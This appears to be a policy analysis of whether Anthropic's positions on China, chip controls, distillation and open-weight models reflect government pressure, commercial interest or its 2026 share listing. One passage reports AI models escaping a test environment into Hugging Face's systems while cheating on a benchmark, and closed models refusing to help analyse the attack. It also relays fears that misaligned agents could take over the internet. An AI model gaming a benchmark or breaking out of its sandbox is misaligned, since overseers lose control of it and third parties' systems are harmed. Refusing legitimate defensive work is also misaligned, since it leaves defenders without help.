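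Anthropic also cooperated where it could. It discussed government uses of Mythos while suing the government in two courts, and it complied with Commerce's order, but it never gave up its last two military restrictions. It had been willing to drop most of its military restrictions even before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the punishment does not entirely explain its cooperation either.

### Why a steady line on China is weak evidence

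Anthropic supported tight chip controls before the government punished it and still does. This doesn't show that government pressure has no effect on what it says about China, because Trump and Hegseth punished it over what the American military could do with Claude, including to Americans, not over its views on China. Nobody offered to lift the designation if Anthropic changed its mind about Nvidia's chips, so it had no direct reason to do so.

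A more useful test would be a threat tied to chip exports, such as an official telling Anthropic to stop attacking Trump's H200 decision. There is no public evidence that this happened. Anthropic's support for chip controls is still some evidence that it was not generally timid. A company desperate to regain favour would probably have dropped an unrelated criticism of the president's policy, or at least stopped repeating it. Anthropic repeated it in May, while Trump was in China and within days of the D.C. Circuit hearing its case, though it also had its usual commercial reason to do so.

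Being tough on China may also have helped Anthropic look loyal. In October 2025, after Sacks attacked the company, Amodei said it was the only frontier AI company to refuse to sell to Chinese-controlled businesses. In February 2026, in the same statement that refused Hegseth's terms, he said that cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Neither dispute involved China, but Amodei raised it to show that Anthropic was still on America's side despite being at odds with the administration.

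Anthropic's supporters have made a similar argument. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and former national-security officials urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in part that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI. That argument lets a judge or a member of Congress side with the company without seeming soft on foreign rivals.

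But only one of Anthropic's two tough positions on China was likely to please the White House. Almost everyone in Washington approves of refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, while opposing Nvidia's sales to China meant contradicting the president. If Anthropic had only wanted to prove its loyalty, it could have kept quiet about the sales. It kept talking about both, which fits sincere belief or commercial interest better than deference. Amodei also held these views in 2024, before he had any quarrel with Washington, so the need to look loyal can't explain why he distrusts China's government, though it can explain when he mentioned China.

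### Did rivals become more cautious?

Henderson's warning points to a possible wider effect, which is that other suppliers could see what had happened to Anthropic and decide to avoid a similar fight. OpenAI signed its classified deal hours after the ban, and Google signed in April. But Hegseth said on February 24 that other suppliers had never objected to his terms, and xAI had already accepted them. At least some of these companies would probably have signed even if Anthropic had not been punished.

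OpenAI publicly opposed the punishment itself. When it published parts of its contract on February 28, it said that the government should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that it had told officials so. Microsoft filed its own brief in San Francisco in March supporting Anthropic. It had a financial reason to do so, because it invests in Anthropic and sells Claude to its customers, but it is also a large Pentagon contractor and so had a lot to lose.

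Others supported Anthropic less openly. Four trade associations, including TechNet, filed a brief backing Anthropic in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026). Their members include many of the largest technology companies, which could support Anthropic this way without putting their own names on its front page. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a separate brief "in their personal capacities". AI workers also told Lin in March that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. Since these workers were willing to say so in public, the chilling effect may be strongest among people who signed nothing.

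None of this involved China. OpenAI spoke more warmly about cooperating with China in May, during the week of Trump's summit with Xi. The summit explains the timing much better than anything that had happened to Anthropic, including the designation less than three months earlier.

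## Whose business gains from curbs on Chinese AI models?

Punishment did not change Anthropic's position on China, but the company also has a commercial reason for that position, which grew stronger in 2026. Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that any business could run on its own computers without paying the developers. Lohn told a congressional commission in April that these models undercut the market for American AI services. He added that even major US companies use them to keep sensitive data on their own servers instead of sending it to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

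In July 2026 Anthropic noted reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. A ban would probably send some customers back to Anthropic and OpenAI.

A request to restrict Chinese models can serve public safety, the national interest and a company's sales at once, so one can infer little about the motive from the request alone. The restrictions a company asked for and those it turned down are more useful evidence.

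### Complaints about copying

The companies complained mostly about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs far less than reaching the same ability from scratch. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as legitimate and widely used, since AI companies distil their own models into cheaper versions. Anthropic objected to rivals who distilled its models using fraudulent accounts and against its terms of service.

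OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately soon after the Chinese company released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, it sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and of finding new ways to hide them. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) notes that OpenAI also released the memo publicly. Mahmood, who testified to the same committee that April, gives the memo's subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". OpenAI was thus presenting a complaint about a competitor as a contest between political systems.

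Anthropic followed on February 23, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes a letter to senators and White House officials alleging nearly 29 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. The exchanges focused on software engineering and on tasks Claude carries out as an agent, which are among the uses Anthropic's customers pay most for.

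According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the alleged extraction ran from April 22 to June 5. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. A single account would therefore look innocent, and only someone who could link thousands of accounts would see a campaign. Outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's analysis of its own records.

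The companies had a practical reason to turn to the US government. Lohn said it was uncertain whether distillation broke US laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage, and Osmonbekov (2026) points out that export controls did not cover it. Anthropic also used the complaint to support tighter export controls, which it already wanted. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited distillation when it called for these controls in July, reasoning that distillation lets Chinese developers do more with the chips they have.

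Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic an awkward messenger because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. OpenAI was in an awkward position too, because it had asked the White House in March 2025 to let American companies train on copyrighted work without permission. Both companies can reply that fake accounts involve deception, unlike reading a public web page, but that doesn't help Anthropic much with the pirated books.

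Companies on very different terms with the administration have accused Chinese companies of distillation, so a shared commercial injury explains the accusations better than fear of officials does. The timing of Anthropic's accusations might suggest that it was trying to look loyal, since it published the February ones the day before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it his ultimatum, and sent the Alibaba letter two days before the Commerce Department restricted its Fable 5 model. But OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, had made much the same complaint 11 days before Anthropic did. Mahmood says that Google and xAI also made the accusation.

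### Washington and Beijing respond

The White House took up the complaint in April 2026. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could use distillation to sell products that seemed comparable at a fraction of the cost. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Administration officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable.

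According to Axios, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation, which produces smaller and more efficient models, "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that using it for covert copying on an industrial scale was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction the companies responsible and add them to the Entity List. Although the list restricts only what Americans may send to a company, Axios reports that listing a Chinese developer would in effect cut off Americans' access to its models unless they had a licence.

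Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, was more cautious that week, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue". He could easily have endorsed sanctions against a cheap competitor, so his answer counts against the idea that OpenAI always used the issue to get protection. Companies do have technical defences. Lohn mentions that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine meant to spoil any model trained to copy the company's product.

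In a joint advisory in September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models including Claude and GPT, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the US of seeking a monopoly. The ministry was right that distillation is common, as Anthropic itself says, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts.

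The government was now defending Anthropic's product against Chinese rivals while the Pentagon still treated Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Officials who disliked the company over military contracts evidently did not let that dispute change their position on China.

### The dispute over open-weight models

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Four days earlier, news had broken that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter, and Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X.

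Commercial interest explains most of the original signatures. Nvidia sells chips no matter who makes the models that run on them, and Microsoft rents out computing power in much the same way. Meta had released many open-weight models. Tom's Hardware notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Huang, who had a commercial motive himself, accused other companies of having one, telling Axios that some hoped the government would create "regulations to their advantage".

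The signatories did not name China, but they still appealed to the AI race. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reports that they argued the US would lead in AI by building a strong open ecosystem. People had used the idea of a race to justify keeping chips from China and then to justify selling them there, and the signatories now used it to justify leaving Chinese models alone.

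Google and OpenAI didn't sign at first but did so over the weekend, although both mainly sell closed models. PPC Land also lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, among the signatories, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the seven companies that had not signed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) argues that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open models, but this doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI signed.

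They may have signed partly because they had to concede little. The letter opposed only "premature restrictions", and in the passage on distillation, which Microsoft also published, the signatories accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern. OpenAI could therefore sign without withdrawing its complaint about DeepSeek. The letter's position was also very close to the one Kratsios had just set out, so signing aligned Google and OpenAI with the White House as well as many software developers. Some deference to the White House is possible, but the wish to stay popular with developers would have been reason enough to sign.

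The safety argument for open models has merit, and an incident that month supported it. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. Nvidia made the same point more generally, writing that defenders need to inspect and adapt AI on their own systems.

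### Amodei's denial

Anthropic's absence from the letter led White House AI adviser David Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). IT-Online repeated a claim that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for more restrictions, but named no source.

Dario Amodei replied in a July 27 Anthropic post that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

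He also explained why a ban would not address either of his main fears. The first was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Stopping American businesses from using published Chinese models would make no difference, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. The second was that someone would use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He wrote that open models make this harder to prevent, because nobody can withdraw them after release, but that the people who would attempt it "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

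He asked Washington for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the open letter, but not with its claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years.

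There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for a ban, and Amodei's argument against one is convincing. But the narrower measures he supports would hurt some of the same competitors, giving Anthropic some of the benefit of a ban. If the government put Moonshot on the Entity List for distillation, American businesses could lose access to Kimi even without a general ban on open models. Mandatory tests would probably also be harder for open models to pass, because their developers cannot monitor use or fix a problem after release.

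### A plan to slow down

The day after Amodei's post, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies petitioned the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, and Anthropic joined them. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), made a fuller case on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within six to 12 months.

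He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law hindered them. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei combined his AI slowdown plan with a call for strict measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to refuse to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action on distillation. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these steps would "widen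 America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thought AI would matter most to the balance of power.

The plan's slowdown and controls depend on each other. If American companies were six months ahead and spent an extra nine months on safety, they would lose their lead unless the controls delayed Chinese developers by more than three months. Someone who fears both careless development and a Chinese lead has good reason to want a slowdown and controls together.

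But Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what such cooperation would look like if the US was also restricting China's access to computing power. The US has combined the two before, signing arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while Washington and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Those treaties, however, mostly limited both sides, while Amodei openly hoped that one side would pull further ahead.

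### Beijing and Trump reject it

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on September 14 that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The paper's news report gave more space to commercial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the paper that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect his company's advantage. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation.

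The Global Times has an obvious bias, since Chinese companies would gain if the US dropped its controls. But Americans said similar things. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow. Some Chinese distrust also seems sincere. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by a DeepSeek researcher who feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and who especially did not want Anthropic to control it.

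Trump dismissed the idea of slowing down. On September 13, 11 days before he was due to meet Xi Jinping, he said that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, however, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei applauded the White House for agreeing with China at the summit to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he still opposed loosening export controls. On December 6 he wrote that the US industry should not pause AI development unless China did too. He thought the chance of China joining was "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

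### Which positions cost Anthropic something?

| Amodei's position | Likely effect on Anthropic's business | Trump administration's position |
|---|---|---|
| Keep powerful chips from China | Helps, by weakening Chinese competitors | Allowed some sales, then tightened rules on remote access |
| Crack down on covert distillation | Helps, by making Claude harder to copy | Agreed and threatened sanctions |
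| Do not ban Chinese open-weight models | Costs sales to cheaper competitors | Divided |
| Require safety tests for all capable models | Adds costs, but probably burdens open models more | Moving towards testing, according to Amodei |
| Admit outside evaluators | Costs some secrecy and control | Encouraged similar steps in a voluntary accord |
| Slow down development | Costs a lot if Anthropic acts alone, much less if everyone slows | Trump played down the need |
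| Coordinate with China | No obvious gain | Agreed to a hotline |

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's positions on distillation and chips better than its position on open models. Anthropic would have wanted the same policies on distillation and chips even if it did not care about authoritarianism. But a company that only wanted protection from competition could have stayed silent while officials considered a ban on open models, and Amodei published arguments against one. He was under public attack at the time, so the statement also helped limit the damage to Anthropic's reputation with developers.

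Slowing down is harder to classify. If every company slows at the same rate, the leader stays ahead and spends less to do so, which is why Karpf and others are suspicious. But rivals gain time to catch up if Anthropic slows alone. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, whether or not its rivals did the same. The delay was short and the company could withstand it, but neither wanting to please Trump nor hoping to beat Chinese competitors explains it well.

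## How does preparing to sell shares affect what a company says?

Amodei published his September essay on slowing AI while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lawyers usually tell executives to say as little as possible during that period. A share sale can therefore give executives a reason to keep quiet about China or the president even if they don't care about licences or contracts. To judge how strong that reason is, we need to know what the law forbids.

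### What the law forbids

The Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement, which for most American companies going public is Form S-1. Congress wanted people to judge shares by a document for which the company is legally responsible rather than by advertising.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reads "offer" broadly. An interview that stirs interest in a coming sale can count as an offer, even if nobody mentions a price. If a company breaks the rule, buyers have a year to sue for their money back, and the SEC can hold up the sale. In August 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company went public. Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole article to its prospectus, the part of the S-1 that investors receive.

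| Stage | Anthropic's dates | What a company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the public filing | Until October 26, 2026 | Publish a bare notice of the planned sale; talk privately to large investors |
| After filing, before the registration takes effect | October 26 to mid-November | Hold a roadshow and offer shares through a preliminary prospectus, but not sell any |
| After the registration takes effect | From mid-November | Sell shares, with a final prospectus |

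On June 1, 2026, Anthropic announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It cited Rule 135, which limits such notices to basic facts about the planned sale, and gave no price, number of shares or reason to buy them. The notice Anthropic (2026) issued on November 10, when it began its roadshow of investor meetings, has more numbers but is just as dry. The company planned to sell about 801 million shares, and existing holders another 24 million, at $70 to $78 each. A company that starts with a confidential draft must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before a roadshow, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so Anthropic began on the first day it could.

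Large investors learn more than the public at this stage. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, was taking questions in meetings with would-be investors before the S-1 became public. The SEC has allowed all companies to hold such meetings with big institutions since 2019.

These rules still let a company argue about policy. An essay on chip exports is not an offer to sell shares, and a plea to slow down AI would be unlikely to promote a fast-growing AI company. Companies can also keep publishing the factual business information they normally give customers. The line is harder to draw when an executive says that AI will transform the economy and that his own company leads the field, because he might say the same thing to sell shares.

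A cautious lawyer may therefore ask an executive to drop a speech that the law allows. This complicates the tests of government influence, because a chief executive who stops talking about China just before a listing may be following legal advice rather than trying to please the White House.

### Why companies warn about almost everything

Once the registration takes effect, investors can sue over any important false statement in the S-1, or any important omission that makes it misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by proving that they checked the document carefully, but the company cannot.

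In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for predictions that turn out wrong, but it excluded initial public offerings. Courts may still dismiss a lawsuit over a prediction if the company printed specific warnings alongside it. Lawyers include almost every danger they can think of, because an extra warning costs little and a missing one could cost the company billions. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them.

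Some companies also have to warn shareholders about other companies' disputes with the government. Figma, which makes design software, used Claude to build AI features for products it sells to federal agencies. In May 2026 it told shareholders that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic could harm those sales, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports.

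### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, describes the president's order that agencies stop using the company's models, the Pentagon's designation and the conflicting court rulings. According to Nolan, the company warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

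Anthropic also named its own opinions as a risk. It wrote that they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It added that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures".

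Anthropic probably wrote "have attracted" partly because of a 2021 ruling, in which a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for allegedly describing a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. Anthropic didn't name Trump or his administration in this warning, though Trump had called Amodei a "perfect little angel" while attacking him in September.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) lists forms of selective treatment that Anthropic thought it might face, including investigations, new licensing requirements, unfavourable decisions on government purchases or security clearances, and immigration measures against its staff. Anthropic did not describe any actual visa case. Some of its other problems with the government were more concrete, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry that Stanciuc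 mentions.

Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that Anthropic "has no plans of changing its behavior". The company's own wording was less defiant. According to Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), it wrote that it had taken part in political processes and "will likely continue" to do so, a phrase that leaves it free to stop. Anthropic also admitted that the rules it supports could slow its growth, and that regulators could use its disclosures to treat it more strictly than less open competitors.

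Anthropic's warnings about China mostly concern business and security. Zhou finds their tone "distinctly adversarial" and reports that Anthropic described how a hacking group backed by the Chinese state manipulated its coding tool in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic warned that the US government might restrict the company's dealings with customers linked to China, and that the Chinese government might retaliate. It also warned that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years, and that export controls on its own models, like those of June 2026, could return and last longer.

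Two of these warnings are about the downsides of policies Anthropic supports. It told investors that American chip controls had already affected global supplies and could change what it pays for computing power, but it has repeatedly asked for tighter controls. It also wrote that strict regulation in the West might let competitors elsewhere move faster, an argument other companies have used against regulation that Anthropic wants. This doesn't mean it had changed its mind, because a company has to tell investors how the policies it supports might hurt them, even if it thinks those policies are worthwhile.

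Anthropic came closest to the language of Amodei's essays when it wrote that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states. Nolan reports that the company said it was committed to working with free societies to counter this.

Risk factors are poor evidence of why a company holds its views. Anthropic's lawyers would have included the warning about political backlash whether Amodei sincerely feared the Chinese government or only wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. The warning does show that Anthropic knew by October that its advocacy could hurt its business, and so knew the risk when it continued. But it does not show that the advocacy hurts Anthropic more than it helps.

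### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX depends on the government much more than Anthropic does. According to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion, or roughly $3.7 billion, came from US agencies. That total includes revenue from xAI and X, Elon Musk's social network.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX | OpenAI |
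|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Public since October 26, 2026 | Public since May 20, 2026 | Confidential draft |
| Listing | Nasdaq, November 2026 | Nasdaq, June 2026 | Not yet listed |
| US government revenue | Expected several hundred million dollars from the public sector in 2026, before the ban | About $3.7 billion in 2025 | No published figure |
| Warning about political speech | Its positions on AI could bring backlash | Musk's statements could help or hurt the company | Not public |

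SpaceX linked its political risks to Musk. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that the company told investors that what he and his other companies say and do "could potentially have a positive or negative impact" on its relations with customers and regulators. Anthropic, by contrast, lists only harmful possible government responses to its own speech.

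Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) describes how Musk's outside activities could threaten SpaceX's government business. Its examples are DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and Brazil, where a judge froze the accounts of SpaceX's satellite internet business in 2024 during a dispute with X. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) contrasts SpaceX's filing with Anthropic's and reports that SpaceX also wrote of fostering strong relationships. SpaceX gets a fifth of its revenue from the government, so it would be expected to write that whatever it thought of the president.

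Musk travelled to China with Trump's business delegation in the month SpaceX published its filing. His main Chinese interests belong to Tesla, a separate company. But if Tesla's dealings with Beijing angered American officials, SpaceX and its shareholders might suffer too, because Musk leads both companies.

OpenAI has yet to list. In June Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said OpenAI would probably make its S-1 public before Anthropic set its share price, which would have let investors compare the two. That does not appear to have happened, although Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* names Cooley and Wachtell as law firms working on OpenAI's listing. While its draft S-1 stays confidential, OpenAI does not have to disclose publicly how a dispute with Washington or competition from China might hurt it, but the limits on promoting its shares already apply.

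### What investors can and cannot do

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was worth $1.4 trillion at the top of the price range in November. If investors' worries about the government had lowered that by 1%, shareholders would have lost $14 billion, 70 times the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon award. A coming share sale therefore gives a company much more reason to avoid a public fight with the president than a defence contract does.

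Fortune reported that within two weeks of its June notice, Anthropic was in Washington arguing against the new export controls, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted on social media that his department had kicked the company out "forever". The department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, said there was definitely regulatory risk.

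Anthropic's S-1 gives little sign that its claims about China and national security became more prominent as the share sale approached. That change would be expected if the company had tried to raise its valuation by seeming vital to the nation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission but also to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". Anthropic's best-known attacks on chip sales to China also came before the June notice.

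Ordinary shareholders have little power to make either Amodei or Musk speak more carefully. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses most of the board. SpaceX told investors that Musk elects its directors for as long as he holds a majority of the votes. Anthropic also had plenty of cash before the listing, $131 billion by Mowshowitz's count, though it has promised to spend several times that on computing power. Investors who dislike an executive's politics can do little except sell their shares or not buy them.

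Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points to the security establishment as another influence on the company. One of the trust's four members runs a leading national-security think tank, which Jacobin takes as a sign that the establishment has a say in how Anthropic is run. Such a trustee might well favour a hard line on China. But Amodei was already calling for limits on China's access to chips in 2024, and people who agree with him on China are more likely to join the trust.

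Anthropic's dispute with the government did not stop investors from buying its shares. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, and trading began soon afterwards. At $78 a share, the offering announced on November 10 would have raised at most $74.0 billion, including every extra share available to the underwriters. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, so Anthropic must have sold more shares or charged a higher price than it had planned a week earlier.

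The dispute may still have lowered the price. Parekh describes talk of a valuation falling from about $2 trillion to about $1 trillion before Anthropic settled on its range. But Mowshowitz points out that the company's growth had also slowed in the third quarter, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall came from politics.

Companies that make AI chips or supply their makers were due to buy about $26 billion of the shares, according to Parekh. The export controls Anthropic wants could reduce some of these investors' sales. But Amodei again opposed loosening the controls in an essay published less than two weeks after the shares were due to be priced, so their investment did not stop him from speaking publicly on the subject.

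### Did Anthropic's statements grow milder?

Anthropic's demands about China hardly changed. It supported tight chip controls before the June notice, while the draft was with the SEC, and after the listing. Amodei made his harshest statement, the comparison with arming North Korea, before the notice, so his tone may have softened slightly, but in September he still openly hoped the controls would widen America's lead.

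Anthropic became more polite towards officials, but the listing is unlikely to have started that change. It began with Amodei's apology in March, nearly three months before the company announced its draft.

Amodei's warnings about AI became more alarming while Anthropic waited to list. In September he warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, a claim an underwriter would not want investors to read. He also affirmed the concerns of an Anthropic whistleblower that month. Lansing argues that he could not have denied them because the company had a draft S-1 on file that confirmed the dangers. Contradicting the draft would have been risky, but Amodei had been warning about these dangers for years and probably would have affirmed the concerns without legal pressure.

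The S-1 appeared six weeks after that essay and was much calmer. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. In his reading, the company promised to let in outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Rijo reports that Anthropic added new text on AI safety when it amended the filing in early November. The essay and the S-1 probably differ more because of their purposes than because Amodei changed his mind, since he wrote the essay to persuade the public and the company's lawyers prepared the S-1 to withstand a lawsuit.

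On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals, which went further than Mowshowitz had expected. Investors in the offering could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had already decided on the delay when its registration took effect, since leaving out a settled plan of that importance might count as a misleading omission. There is no public evidence that it had. But now that the public owns its shares, shareholders can sue over an essay on safety or China, and the White House can still rebuke the company for it.

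## What do lobbying, donations and pledges to the president show?

American companies also have to report their lobbying every quarter under a 1995 law, and most political groups have to name their donors. These records offer a check on what executives say in public. If a company talks constantly about China but rarely lobbies on China policy, it probably cares more about other issues.

### What a lobbying report leaves out

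A company with its own lobbyists reports roughly how much it spent, who lobbied for it and what they discussed. The U.S. House of Representatives tells companies to describe the bills and sections that interested them, and to list only the chamber or agency they contacted, not the individual people. Companies don't have to say which side they took.

Lobbying reports have serious gaps. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls in early 2026. Anthropic wanted tighter controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones, but the lobbying reports alone don't show that. The law also doesn't count people as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive can phone the president without appearing on the company's list of lobbyists.

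### Who lobbies on what

The table gives each company's spending in the second quarter of 2026. The Nvidia figure comes from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and the rest come from Axios and Issue One. Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics, gives higher figures for Google's parent company ($5.3 million) and Microsoft (about $3 million).

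| Company | Spending, April–June 2026 | Main subjects, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99m | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $3.57m | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, worker training |
| Microsoft | $2.69m | AI in education, tax, digital trade, cloud computing |
| Anthropic | $1.97m | Export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards, defence procurement |
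| Nvidia | $1.25m | Export control rules |
| OpenAI | $1.2m | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing, infrastructure |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Much of its lobbying concerns children and privacy, so total spending is a poor guide to how much a company cares about China policy. Nvidia spends far less, but its $4.9 million in 2025 was seven times what it spent in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). The increase is easy to understand, because in 2025 Washington closed and then partly reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia and threatened its sales elsewhere.

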